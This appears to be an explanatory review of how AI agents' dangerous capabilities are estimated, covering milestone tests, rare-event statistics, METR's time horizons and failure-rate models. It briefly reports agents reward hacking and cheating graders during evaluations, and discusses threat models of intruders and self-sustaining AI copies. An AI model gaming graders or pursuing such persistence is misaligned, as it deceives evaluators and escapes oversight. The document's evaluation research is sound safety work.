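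Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which should have favoured the method. They expect the error to grow on realistic tasks, such as debugging a large codebase, where an agent could sensibly fix any of several faults first.

Expert best-of-N did much worse. Its estimates were too low on every task and had little relation to the true rates. The repeated-doubling task shows why. The agent has to submit 1, then keep doubling the number and submitting the result. It did this correctly in 96% of runs, but the expert method estimated 0.4%. The formula halves the estimate for each action even when the expert accepts the model's top proposal, so accepting eight top proposals gives 1/2⁸, or 0.4%.

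The standard way to correct for help of this kind is importance sampling. An evaluator samples from a process that produces successes more often, then multiplies each result by p/q, where p is its probability without help and q is its probability with help. If almost any proposal would have moved the task forward, the expert has changed little and the correction should be close to 1, but the milestone method's formula never gives more than 1/2.

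A better table for converting bits to probabilities would not fix this. Højmark and colleagues imagine adding trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world" at the end. Each step adds at least one bit of help but barely changes the success rate. With enough of them, the easy task needs as many bits as a hard one, so the same number of bits corresponds to two very different success rates. The 11,046 bits for Gemini 1.5 Pro illustrate the problem, since taken literally they would put its chance of completing all ten tasks at one in 10 to the power of 3,325.

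The formula can also overestimate the probability of success at a single step. Suppose only one of 16 proposals is good, and the model assigns it the highest probability. The formula gives it a probability of 1/2, when the agent on its own might choose it one time in 16. The experimenters also left out expert runs that failed, and this should have raised the estimates. The estimates were still too low, so the penalty on ordinary steps must have outweighed both effects.

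### Clean starting points

Multiplying milestone rates can also make an agent look more capable than it is. As with replication skills tested separately, the agent doesn't have to deal with any problems its own earlier work would have left, because a golden solution replaces that work.

Suppose an agent finishes a milestone leaving a tidy state half the time and a messy one the other half. It passes the next milestone 80% of the time from a tidy state and 10% of the time from a messy one, so its real success rate there is 45%. A test that starts from the tidy golden state gives 80%. If the same gap occurs at four milestones in a row, multiplying the test results gives an estimate about ten times too high.

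Something like this happened on the script task. Only seven of the 100 runs passed its first milestone, and the scripts they produced were poor. When the researchers started the second milestone from those scripts, the estimate for the whole task was 0.1%. When they started it from a human-written solution, the estimate was 4.3%, which implies that the success rate on the second milestone rose from around 1% to more than 50%. The agent met the strict standard once in 100 full runs. Starting from the human-written solution therefore probably gave too high an estimate, though a single success is weak evidence for the true rate.

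A golden start can also put an agent at a disadvantage, because it has to continue work that it did not do and may not understand. Another source of underestimates is a hidden cause that affects a whole run. In a simple example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, one user in ten knows how to instruct the agent properly, and the agent passes both milestones of a task for that user and neither for anyone else. With a random user at each milestone, both rates are 10% and the product is 1%, but the true rate is 10%. Starting the second milestone from the agent's own successful runs, with the same instructions, would avoid this error.

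Missed routes lower the estimate and clean starts usually raise it, so the direction of the error depends on the task and on how the testers prepare the starting points. An estimate of one in 830 could easily be too high or too low by a factor of ten.

### Uses for a safety assessor

Neither the milestone product nor its 97.5% bound should serve as an upper limit on what an agent can do, because underestimates give false reassurance. The bound accounts for the small number of runs but not for routes that the testers never thought of.

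The method is more reliable when a task has only one plausible way to complete it. This is nearly true of the Bitcoin wallet task, because an agent has to download the software before creating a wallet, and create the wallet before generating an address.

Milestones are also useful for comparing models that all score zero on the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 56% of Google's milestones and Gemini 1.0 Ultra 36%, a difference that does not show up in their end-to-end scores. Google has also used other partial scores as early warnings. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) compares the model's average score on a set of AI research tasks with a warning threshold, which the model had not reached.

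An assessor can also see which milestone most limits the agent's chance of finishing. In the worked example, the agent passes the last milestone only 10% of the time. If a human accomplice did that part, the chance of finishing would rise from one in 830 to one in 83, whereas help with the first milestone would only double it.

Even an accurate estimate of one in 830 would not show that the risk is low, since 1,000 cheap, independent attempts would give an attacker a 70% chance of at least one success.

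### Later work on rare successes

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues extended the milestone method to many attempts and found that the risk depends heavily on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Let B be the number of attempts, where each attempt is one try at one milestone, k the number of milestones, and p the small chance of passing a milestone on each try, which is the same for every milestone. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of finishing is about B × pᵏ. If it keeps every milestone it has passed, the chance is about (Bp)ᵏ/k!, where k! is k × (k − 1) × … × 1. With four very hard milestones and 100 attempts, keeping progress makes the agent about 40,000 times more likely to finish.

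They applied this to the 40 failures on "Implement paper". If a failure erases all progress, the record supports a completion chance of at most 1% over 185 attempts, at 97.5% confidence. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports that limit for only 10 attempts. An intruder who keeps a stolen password after a failed run is closer to the second case, so the same 40 failures are much less reassuring there.

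Stronger guarantees quickly become impractical. To show that the chance of completing four milestones over a million attempts is at most one in 10,000, testers would need about 1,200 failed runs if failures erase all progress, and about 16 million if they erase none. These figures also assume that the agent would do no better from the states it reaches in real use than from the ones the testers prepared, which milestone tests cannot check. The model also excludes skipped milestones and other routes, so it does not solve the problem that Højmark and colleagues found.

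A more direct solution to the problem of clean starts is to restart agents from states they actually reached. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) does this by replaying an agent's recorded commands in a fresh software container and checking at every step that the output and changed files match the original run. It saves the state every five steps until step 50 and every ten after that, then runs the agent many times from each saved state. The share of those runs that succeed is the agent's estimated chance of success from that state. The paper uses this procedure to find where failed runs went wrong, but it could also give a milestone test realistic starting points.

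*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) combines results across tasks instead. It uses a few attempts at each of many problems to predict pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, for large k. The method assumes that the problems' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and fits its shape to the observed successes and failures. It spends more attempts on the hardest problems, since those determine how pass@k grows when k is large. The method is for repeated attempts at a prompt and assumes that attempts are independent, so it does not cover an agent that learns from its failures. If no problem in the set produces a success, the prediction depends almost entirely on the assumed curve.

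*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) also extrapolates from small tests to the scale of public use. It estimates how likely each test query is to produce an unwanted output, then fits a curve to the highest estimates.

Højmark and colleagues had recommended using older statistical methods for rare events, and several researchers have since applied them to language model outputs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* uses importance sampling with the proper correction, p/q, but the estimate becomes unstable if the altered sampling process rarely produces some kinds of rare output that the original model does produce, because a few samples then receive enormous weights.

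*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses adaptive multilevel splitting, which is closer to the milestone method. It scores many samples, discards the lowest-scoring ones, copies the rest with small changes, and repeats this with a higher threshold each time. Multiplying together the fraction of samples kept in each round gives the estimated probability of the rare event. The samples' scores determine the thresholds, so nobody has to choose milestones in advance.

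*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy". Long agent tasks are a particularly hard case. Splitting needs a score that rises as a sample gets closer to the rare event. For an agent halfway through a network attack, the obvious score is the number of milestones passed, but using it would again assume a fixed route, the assumption that made the original method miss successes.

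## METR's time horizon for software tasks

METR's time horizon is based on success at whole tasks, many of them much shorter than the ones that worry risk assessors, whereas Google's milestone method uses success at parts of a long task. METR records only whether an agent finished each task, works out how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and expresses its ability as a task length. The measure accepts any route to the right result, which avoids the main error of the milestone method, but it gives no credit for a run that nearly succeeded.

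An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long humans take to complete it, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also lists 80% horizons, which are shorter.

### Timing people and scoring agents

METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, took a few seconds. One of the longer ones, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, took eight hours. The researchers collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, from professionals with about five years' experience on average.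 A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. The researchers estimated the length of tasks that had no successful attempts.

Agents then attempt the same tasks. METR makes six independent runs per task (Kwa and colleagues made about eight), with limits on time and tokens. It uses software and human reviewers to check for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score without doing the task as intended, and can rescore runs where this happened.

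Many tasks are scored pass or fail. For tasks with a continuous score, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. This is usually the target score that the human testers also had to reach. For the eight-hour research tasks in the RE-Bench suite, it is the average score that people achieved in seven to nine hours. If the pass mark is a 30-fold speedup of a program, an agent that achieves a 29-fold speedup fails, just like an agent that changes nothing.

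The pass mark makes the horizon a measure of end-to-end completion, but it can also hide progress below the mark. If each new model came closer to the mark without reaching it, the success rate would stay at zero and then rise suddenly once a model passed. On one RE-Bench task, Claude Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 0% and its successor, Opus 4.6, had 100%, but these rates don't show how close Opus 4.5 came to passing. Still, using the continuous scores did not change one of Kwa and colleagues' main findings, that OpenAI's o3 was ahead of the long-run trend.

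### The curve, with one model's figures

METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h50)^b)

P(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h50 is the 50% horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h50, P is 1/2 whatever the value of b. Setting P to 0.8 gives (t/h50)^b = 1/4, so the 80% horizon is

h80 = h50 × 4^(−1/b)

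This is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time. It assumes that each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor, 2^(−b). METR gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar tasks. To get a 95% confidence interval, it refits the curve to thousands of random resamples of the task families, tasks and runs.

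In March 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. These figures imply that b is 0.595, so each doubling of a task's length reduces the odds of success by about a third. The curve predicts a success rate of 95% on six-minute tasks, 81% on one-hour tasks, 66% on four-hour tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks, the longest in the suite.

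A model with the same 50% horizon and a b of 1 would have an 80% horizon of three hours and succeed on only 29% of 30-hour tasks. The 50% horizon alone would not distinguish this model from Opus 4.6, which is less reliable on short tasks but better on long ones.

### What a 12-hour horizon does not mean

Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the model can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also does not count a long series of short jobs as a long task, so it would treat a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

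An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every 12-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance on every task, all six runs would have had the same result on only 3% of tasks.

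The human times come from people who had never seen the project before. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors like these with the regular maintainers of METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix the same issues. If that ratio held generally, a task that takes a contractor 12 hours would take an insider between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours. The contractor's time is probably the fairer comparison for an intruder in an unfamiliar network. For research automation, it may overstate the agent's ability, because the agent would be replacing staff who know their own code well.

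Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. A METR follow-up found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks. Evaluators estimate a separate horizon for cyberattacks. Even within software, METR's tasks are less messy than most real work. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment, and agents did worse on messier tasks than on others of the same length. Agents also score lower when people review the whole result than when automatic tests grade it.

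### From GPT-2 to the January 2026 suite

In the 2025 paper, the 50% horizon rose from about 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for o3. It doubled every 207 days on average, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate.

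The researchers read a sample of failed runs to see what had changed. In 12 of 31 failures, an agent built on a 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work, much like the looping agents in METR's replication tests. OpenAI's later o1 did this in 2 of 32 failures. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The two sets of failures are not directly comparable, because o1 was failing at harder tasks.

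In January 2026, METR released a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the length of the rest. Models' measured time horizons changed noticeably with the new suite.

| Model | 50% horizon on the 2025 suite (95% interval) | 50% horizon on TH1.1 (95% interval) | Change |
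|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 min (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min (44–144) | 101 min (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) | +11% |

METR attributed most of the changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and only a small part to its move to new testing software. Estimates fell for older models and rose for recent ones, so progress looked faster. The estimated doubling time fell by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023 and from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024, even though the new tasks were broadly the same kind as the old ones.

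### Running out of hard tasks

A horizon is easiest to measure when the agent passes most short tasks and fails most long ones. By early 2026, the best agents passed too many of the long tasks for their horizons to be measured precisely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and did not take the central estimate of 12 hours literally.

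In May, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current task suite. A result like this can still justify concern, since it shows that an agent completes many tasks that take people a working day or more. It is much less useful for reassurance, because a developer cannot use it to argue that a model cannot complete 50-hour tasks.

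Cheating made the next estimate even less certain. In June, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours if runs with cheating counted as failures, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. The lower figure is below METR's February estimate for Opus 4.6, and the higher one is nine times the length of the longest task in TH1.1. When an agent already passes most of the long tasks, a few more passes can flatten the curve and move its 50% point far beyond the longest task in the suite.

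When an agent tricks the grader, counting the run as either a success or a failure can mislead a risk assessment. Counting it as a success overstates the agent's ability, because the agent has not shown that it can do the task. But it might have done the task properly if cheating had been impossible, so counting the run as a failure could give false reassurance. The safest course would be to close the loophole and run the task again.

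### The November 2026 update

On 20 November, METR replaced the saturated chart with a new one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results from METR's evaluations of public models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new suite, TH2, adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work.

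*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), using figures from The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. This is between the doubling times METR calculated in January for the periods since 2023 and since 2024, so the longer tasks have not revealed a slowdown.

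Progress has been faster than people at METR expected. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours, about a working week. Kwa and colleagues had projected that the horizon would reach a month of work, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 167 hours around mid-2027.

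The meaning of a one-month horizon is less clear. One of the 2025 paper's main authors, writing for METR, pointed out that most projects of that length require people to work together, while every task in the suite at that time was self-contained. The tests would not show whether an agent could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who gets none.

The update also covered work that depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America nonetheless reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A strict pass mark might have hidden much of that improvement.

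These results matter most for research automation. Developers can train models intensively on coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. This is harder for choosing a research direction, where success may take months to become apparent. In 2025, METR made the related point that any software task a program can grade can also be used for training, so such tasks tend to make agents look better than they are at real work. OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite.

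The judgment tasks are too few to show that AI systems will remain poor at research. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. For now, an assessor has one measure that is rising quickly on checkable tasks and scattered evidence that AI systems' judgment lags behind their performance on those tasks.

### Few long tasks and uncertain lengths

Most statistical criticism of the time horizon concerns its exact value, and much of it comes from METR itself. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. TH1.1 has only 228 tasks, ranging from one second to 30 hours, so a handful can have a large effect. When METR left out the 34 tasks it has published, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from the five RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and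 METR thought the high scores were legitimate. Opus 4.6 may just be very good at that type of problem.

The human times are also uncertain. METR estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Because of these errors, the tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many whose times are too high, which raises the horizons of the best agents. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise, measuring the effect and extrapolating back to zero noise. The correction lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%.

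That correction is very rough, since adding as much noise as the data already contained sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. A simpler check treated every task as taking at most eight hours. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by only 10–15%, and some were still above eight hours, so gross overestimates of the longest tasks cannot explain their high scores.

METR leaves out failed human attempts, which pushes its horizon estimates down. If someone works on a task for ten hours and fails, the task probably takes more than ten hours. In a reanalysis of METR's data, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for these failures raised the horizons by 28–47%. METR accepted in 2025 that including them would make tasks look longer, but left them out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. The noise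 correction lowers the horizons by a similar amount, so it alone is not a good reason to assume that the published horizon is too high.

The trend is much less sensitive to these errors than the horizons are. ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current rate of progress, horizons grow by that much in just over four months. An error of this size could matter a lot to a company deciding whether its next model has crossed a risk threshold, but it hardly affects a forecast for 2030.

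If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are, which could bias the trend too. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data to check this.

### The shape of the curve

METR's formula has only two adjustable numbers to fit an agent's results on tasks of every length. Strong agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and fitting these failures makes the whole curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. To show this effect, METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better.

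The 80% horizon is therefore not a separate measurement of reliability. An agent that improves only on its hardest tasks will have a flatter curve, so its 80% horizon may fall even though it hasn't become worse at any task. In 2025, a METR author described the 80% figure as something of an afterthought and recommended a more flexible curve for anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

METR then tried 11 other ways of fitting the data. The results for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% and 2 at 80%. A version of the original formula in which every model has the same b gave the best predictions for tasks left out of the fit. The table shows the results of that version and some of the other checks. METR did not directly publish the figures marked "about", which are calculated from the percentage changes it reported.

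| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Same b for every model | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Corrected for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same correction | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

METR argues in its defence that reasonable choices generally leave the horizon inside its published interval. Every row does fall inside it, but the interval is so wide that this is not very reassuring, and the last row is almost exactly at the lower end of 5.3 hours. The ratio between the two horizons also changes, from ten with the standard method to about five when all models share the same b. Anyone who uses that ratio to infer how agents fail over the course of a task has to allow for this change.

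Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned a more basic assumption, that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They used item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. Using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, they replaced METR's straight line with a spline, a flexible smooth curve. They fitted one spline shared by all the models, whereas METR had tried fitting a separate spline to each model.

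The spline was close to METR's straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so a 30-minute task was not much harder for AI models than a two-minute one. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian's two new statistical models predicted results on unseen task families better than METR's approach on all 12 of their measures. Much of the gain in accuracy came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new horizon estimates were outside METR's 95% intervals.

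They also found that repeated runs all had the same result for 83% of model-task pairs, far more than the 60% or so that METR's formula predicted. GPT-5's even split between tasks it always passed, tasks it always failed and tasks it sometimes passed was therefore part of a general pattern.

The evidence of rapid progress holds up under Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis. They did not dispute the exponential trend, and when they plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it to human time, the result was almost identical to METR's chart after rescaling. They questioned what a given increase in hours means. The flat region no longer affects the best models, whose horizons are far above 30 minutes, but there could be another flat or steep stretch among longer tasks. If so, part of the rise from 12 hours to a working week might reflect the tasks more than improvement in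 the agents.

### Which success rate suits which threat

The 50% level is convenient because the formula estimates it directly, but no threat model depends on exactly that rate. For research automation, the right level depends on how long it takes to check the agent's work. Suppose a job takes a researcher ten hours and an agent gets it right half the time. If checking the result takes one hour, the researcher spends six hours on average: one hour checking, plus a 50% chance of having to do the ten-hour job. If checking takes six hours, the average rises to 11 hours, which is longer than doing the job without the agent. A METR author thought in 2025 that some critical work that is hard to check would be worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

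A 10% success rate could be enough for intruders who can try many targets and do not mind being caught at most of them, but an intruder with one chance at a well-defended network would want 80% or better.

A low success rate may be enough for a population of copies to grow, but a copy must succeed more consistently to stay online. If it has to complete one task every month to keep running, an 80% success rate gives it a 7% chance of lasting a year, while a 99% success rate gives it an 89% chance.

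METR does not report a 99% horizon because it cannot measure one. The formula would give Opus 4.6 a figure of about 19 seconds, but this depends on the part of the curve that fits worst. A METR author estimated in 2025 that a real measurement would need about 300 very different tasks at each length, which is more than TH1.1 contains in total. A number of that size is reasonable, since an agent with a true success rate of 99% would pass 300 tasks in a row only about 5% of the time. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

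METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons do. This is weak evidence, since both of those horizons come from the same two-parameter curve.

An assessor worried about attackers has more use for time horizons at low success rates, but the suite is no better at measuring those for the strongest agents. The formula gives Opus 4.6 a 10% horizon of about 480 hours, which is 16 times the length of the longest task in TH1.1. Testers would have to let an agent attempt long attacks to find out which ones it could complete once in ten tries.

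## The constant failure rate model of long tasks

METR's curve shows how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, but not why. A 16-hour task might be just two eight-hour jobs in a row, so it is not obvious why an agent that can do eight hours of work should fail at 16. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, offered a simple explanation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need rather than the time the agent takes. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one eight-hour job would then have a 25% chance of completing two in a row.

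### Half-lives

Statisticians use the term hazard rate for the chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far. If this failure rate is a constant λ, the chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes is

S(t) = e^(−λt)

Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life, h50 = (ln 2)/λ. Substituting this gives S(t) = 2^(−t/h50), so doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Setting S(t) equal to p gives the horizon at any other success rate:

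h_p = h50 × (ln p / ln 0.5)

For 80%, the ratio of logarithms is 0.322. As a rough check, three stretches with an 80% chance of success each have a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of all succeeding, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon.

| Success rate | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 59 minutes | Delay if horizons double every 7 months | Delay if they double every 3.6 months |
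|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.322 | 19 min | 11 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 0.152 | 9 min | 19 months | 10 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 51 s | 43 months | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 5 s | 66 months | 34 months |

The delay is the time between the 50% horizon reaching a given length and the stricter horizon reaching it. Ord used the seven-month doubling time METR measured in 2025. The faster doubling time is the late-2026 figure Faisal reports.

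The earlier calculation for a 32-step network attack has a constant failure rate because every step carries the same independent risk and any failure ends the run. Ord's model also covers tasks that don't divide into equal steps. It requires only that the chance of success depend on the total time a human would need, so that one 60-minute task is as hard as six ten-minute tasks in a row.

In the model, an agent that has worked correctly for five hours is also exactly as likely to fail in the next minute as one that has just started. Ord thought this would be surprising for something that reasons, and took it as a hint that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

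### What Ord had to go on

The best agent at the time, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. From the 50% horizon, the constant-rate model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, well within the error of the estimates. Ord also fitted exponential curves to METR's results for six agents. They matched some agents' results better than METR's curve and others worse, and did about as well overall with one adjustable number instead of two. A constant rate would also explain why the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at the same speed, since halving λ doubles both.

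The human testers in METR's data did not fit the model. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they should have succeeded about 6% of the time on 12-hour tasks, but their success rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed steps, but also that the pattern could come from combining testers of different ability.

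Ord presented all this as suggestive, claiming that something like a constant failure rate seemed roughly true on one set of tasks. Ord called for a formal comparison with METR's curve and for tests on other tasks.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) later applied the constant failure rate model to 22 AI models on mathematical programming problems. The half-lives ranged from 0.12 hours for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 4.07 hours for GPT-5.4, and they were close to the 50% horizons from a METR-style curve. The fit for GPT-5.4 looked excellent with the problems sorted by length into four, five or six groups, but it was clearly worse with seven or eight. GPT-5.4's estimated half-life ranged from 3.76 hours with five groups to 5.01 hours with eight.

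### The prediction for newer models

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, so the constant failure rate model predicts an 80% horizon of about 3 hours 50 minutes. METR's estimate was 1 hour 10 minutes. The constant failure rate model also underestimates success on long tasks, giving Opus an 18% chance of completing a 30-hour task, while METR's curve gives 37%.

The slope of METR's curve, b, provides a more general test. If every task had the same constant failure rate per minute, the log odds of success would fall by more than one unit for each unit of log time at every length, so the fitted b would be above 1. For Opus 4.6, b is 0.595. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's data and found a b above 1 for 15 of 32 models on the 2025 suite but for only one of 20 on the January 2026 suite. Many models appear in both sets of results, so the new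 tasks probably account for part of the change.

For a 50% horizon of 40 hours, roughly that of the strongest models in November 2026, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of nearly 13 hours. A curve as shallow as Opus 4.6's would give just under four hours.

### A failure rate that falls during the task

One explanation for the gap is that agents fail most often early in a task and become safer as they go. Hamilton (2026) tested this with the Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter k to the exponential:

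S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

The parameter s sets the overall time scale, and k determines how the failure rate changes during the task. The rate is constant when k is 1, falls when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower failure rates overall but no consistent change in k. Hamilton interpreted the results as a sign that agents overcome problems as they work, and that people do so better.

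This persuaded Ord, who gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). With a k of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 15% of the 50% horizon, which would be 1 hour 49 minutes for Opus 4.6. That is much closer to METR's figure than the original prediction was.

However, the Weibull curve and METR's curve each fit better for seven of the 14 language models that Hamilton compared. The curves differ most where there is least data, and Ord noted that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's does. Claude Opus 4.5 also puzzled Ord because it had a long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. A lower k would have fully explained this, but its k was similar to other models'.

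### A mixture of easy and hard tasks

The curve could also have this shape if the failure rate were constant within each task but differed between tasks. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half ten hours. The agent succeeds on 72% of one-hour tasks. A single constant rate based on that figure would predict 7% success on eight-hour tasks, but the agent succeeds on 29%, nearly all of them the easier kind. The failure rate seems to fall as tasks get longer because a growing share of the successes are on the easier kind.

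Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proved that whenever b is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can reproduce METR's curve exactly. Such a mixture can also reproduce a Weibull curve with k below 1, so Hamilton's result does not show that agents become more reliable as they work.

Repeated runs show that failure rates differ greatly between tasks. METR ran GPT-5 six times on each task and found that, of the tasks near its horizon, it solved about a third every time and failed another third every time. If the failure rate were constant across tasks, all six runs would have had the same result on only 3–7% of these tasks.

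Moss (2026), in an analysis that Zhao describes, let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

Zhao also used repeated runs to test whether the failure rate changes during a task. If each task has its own constant rate, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of an equally demanding two-hour task succeeds. If the rate falls during a task, the single task with the same chance of success would be longer than two hours, and if the rate rises, it would be shorter.

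For the median model on the January 2026 suite, the match came at about 1.6 times the length. A study by Merlet Echavarría that Zhao cites similarly found that requiring four successes out of four shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.4, whereas constant failure rates would have shortened it by a factor of four. Taken at face value, both results mean that the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of Hamilton's conclusion. An anonymous 2026 conference submission, also described by Zhao, reached the same result with another method.

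But the evidence for a rising rate is fragile. Nine of the ten leading models had confidence intervals that excluded a constant or falling rate, but none did when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people. The method also assumes that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones. If they are harder, the agent's failure rate will appear to rise during each task even if it does not. The evidence for a falling rate is even weaker, because its main support was a curve that a mixture of tasks explains equally well.

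### An artefact of the fitted curve

Part of the gap may come from METR's formula, in which a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve. METR's alternative analyses of Opus 4.6 roughly indicate how large this part is. For each analysis, the table multiplies the 50% horizon by Ord's factor of 0.322 and compares the result with the 80% horizon.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% horizon predicted by a constant rate | 80% horizon from the fit | Predicted ÷ fitted |
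|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 3 h 51 min | about 1 h 10 min | 3.3 |
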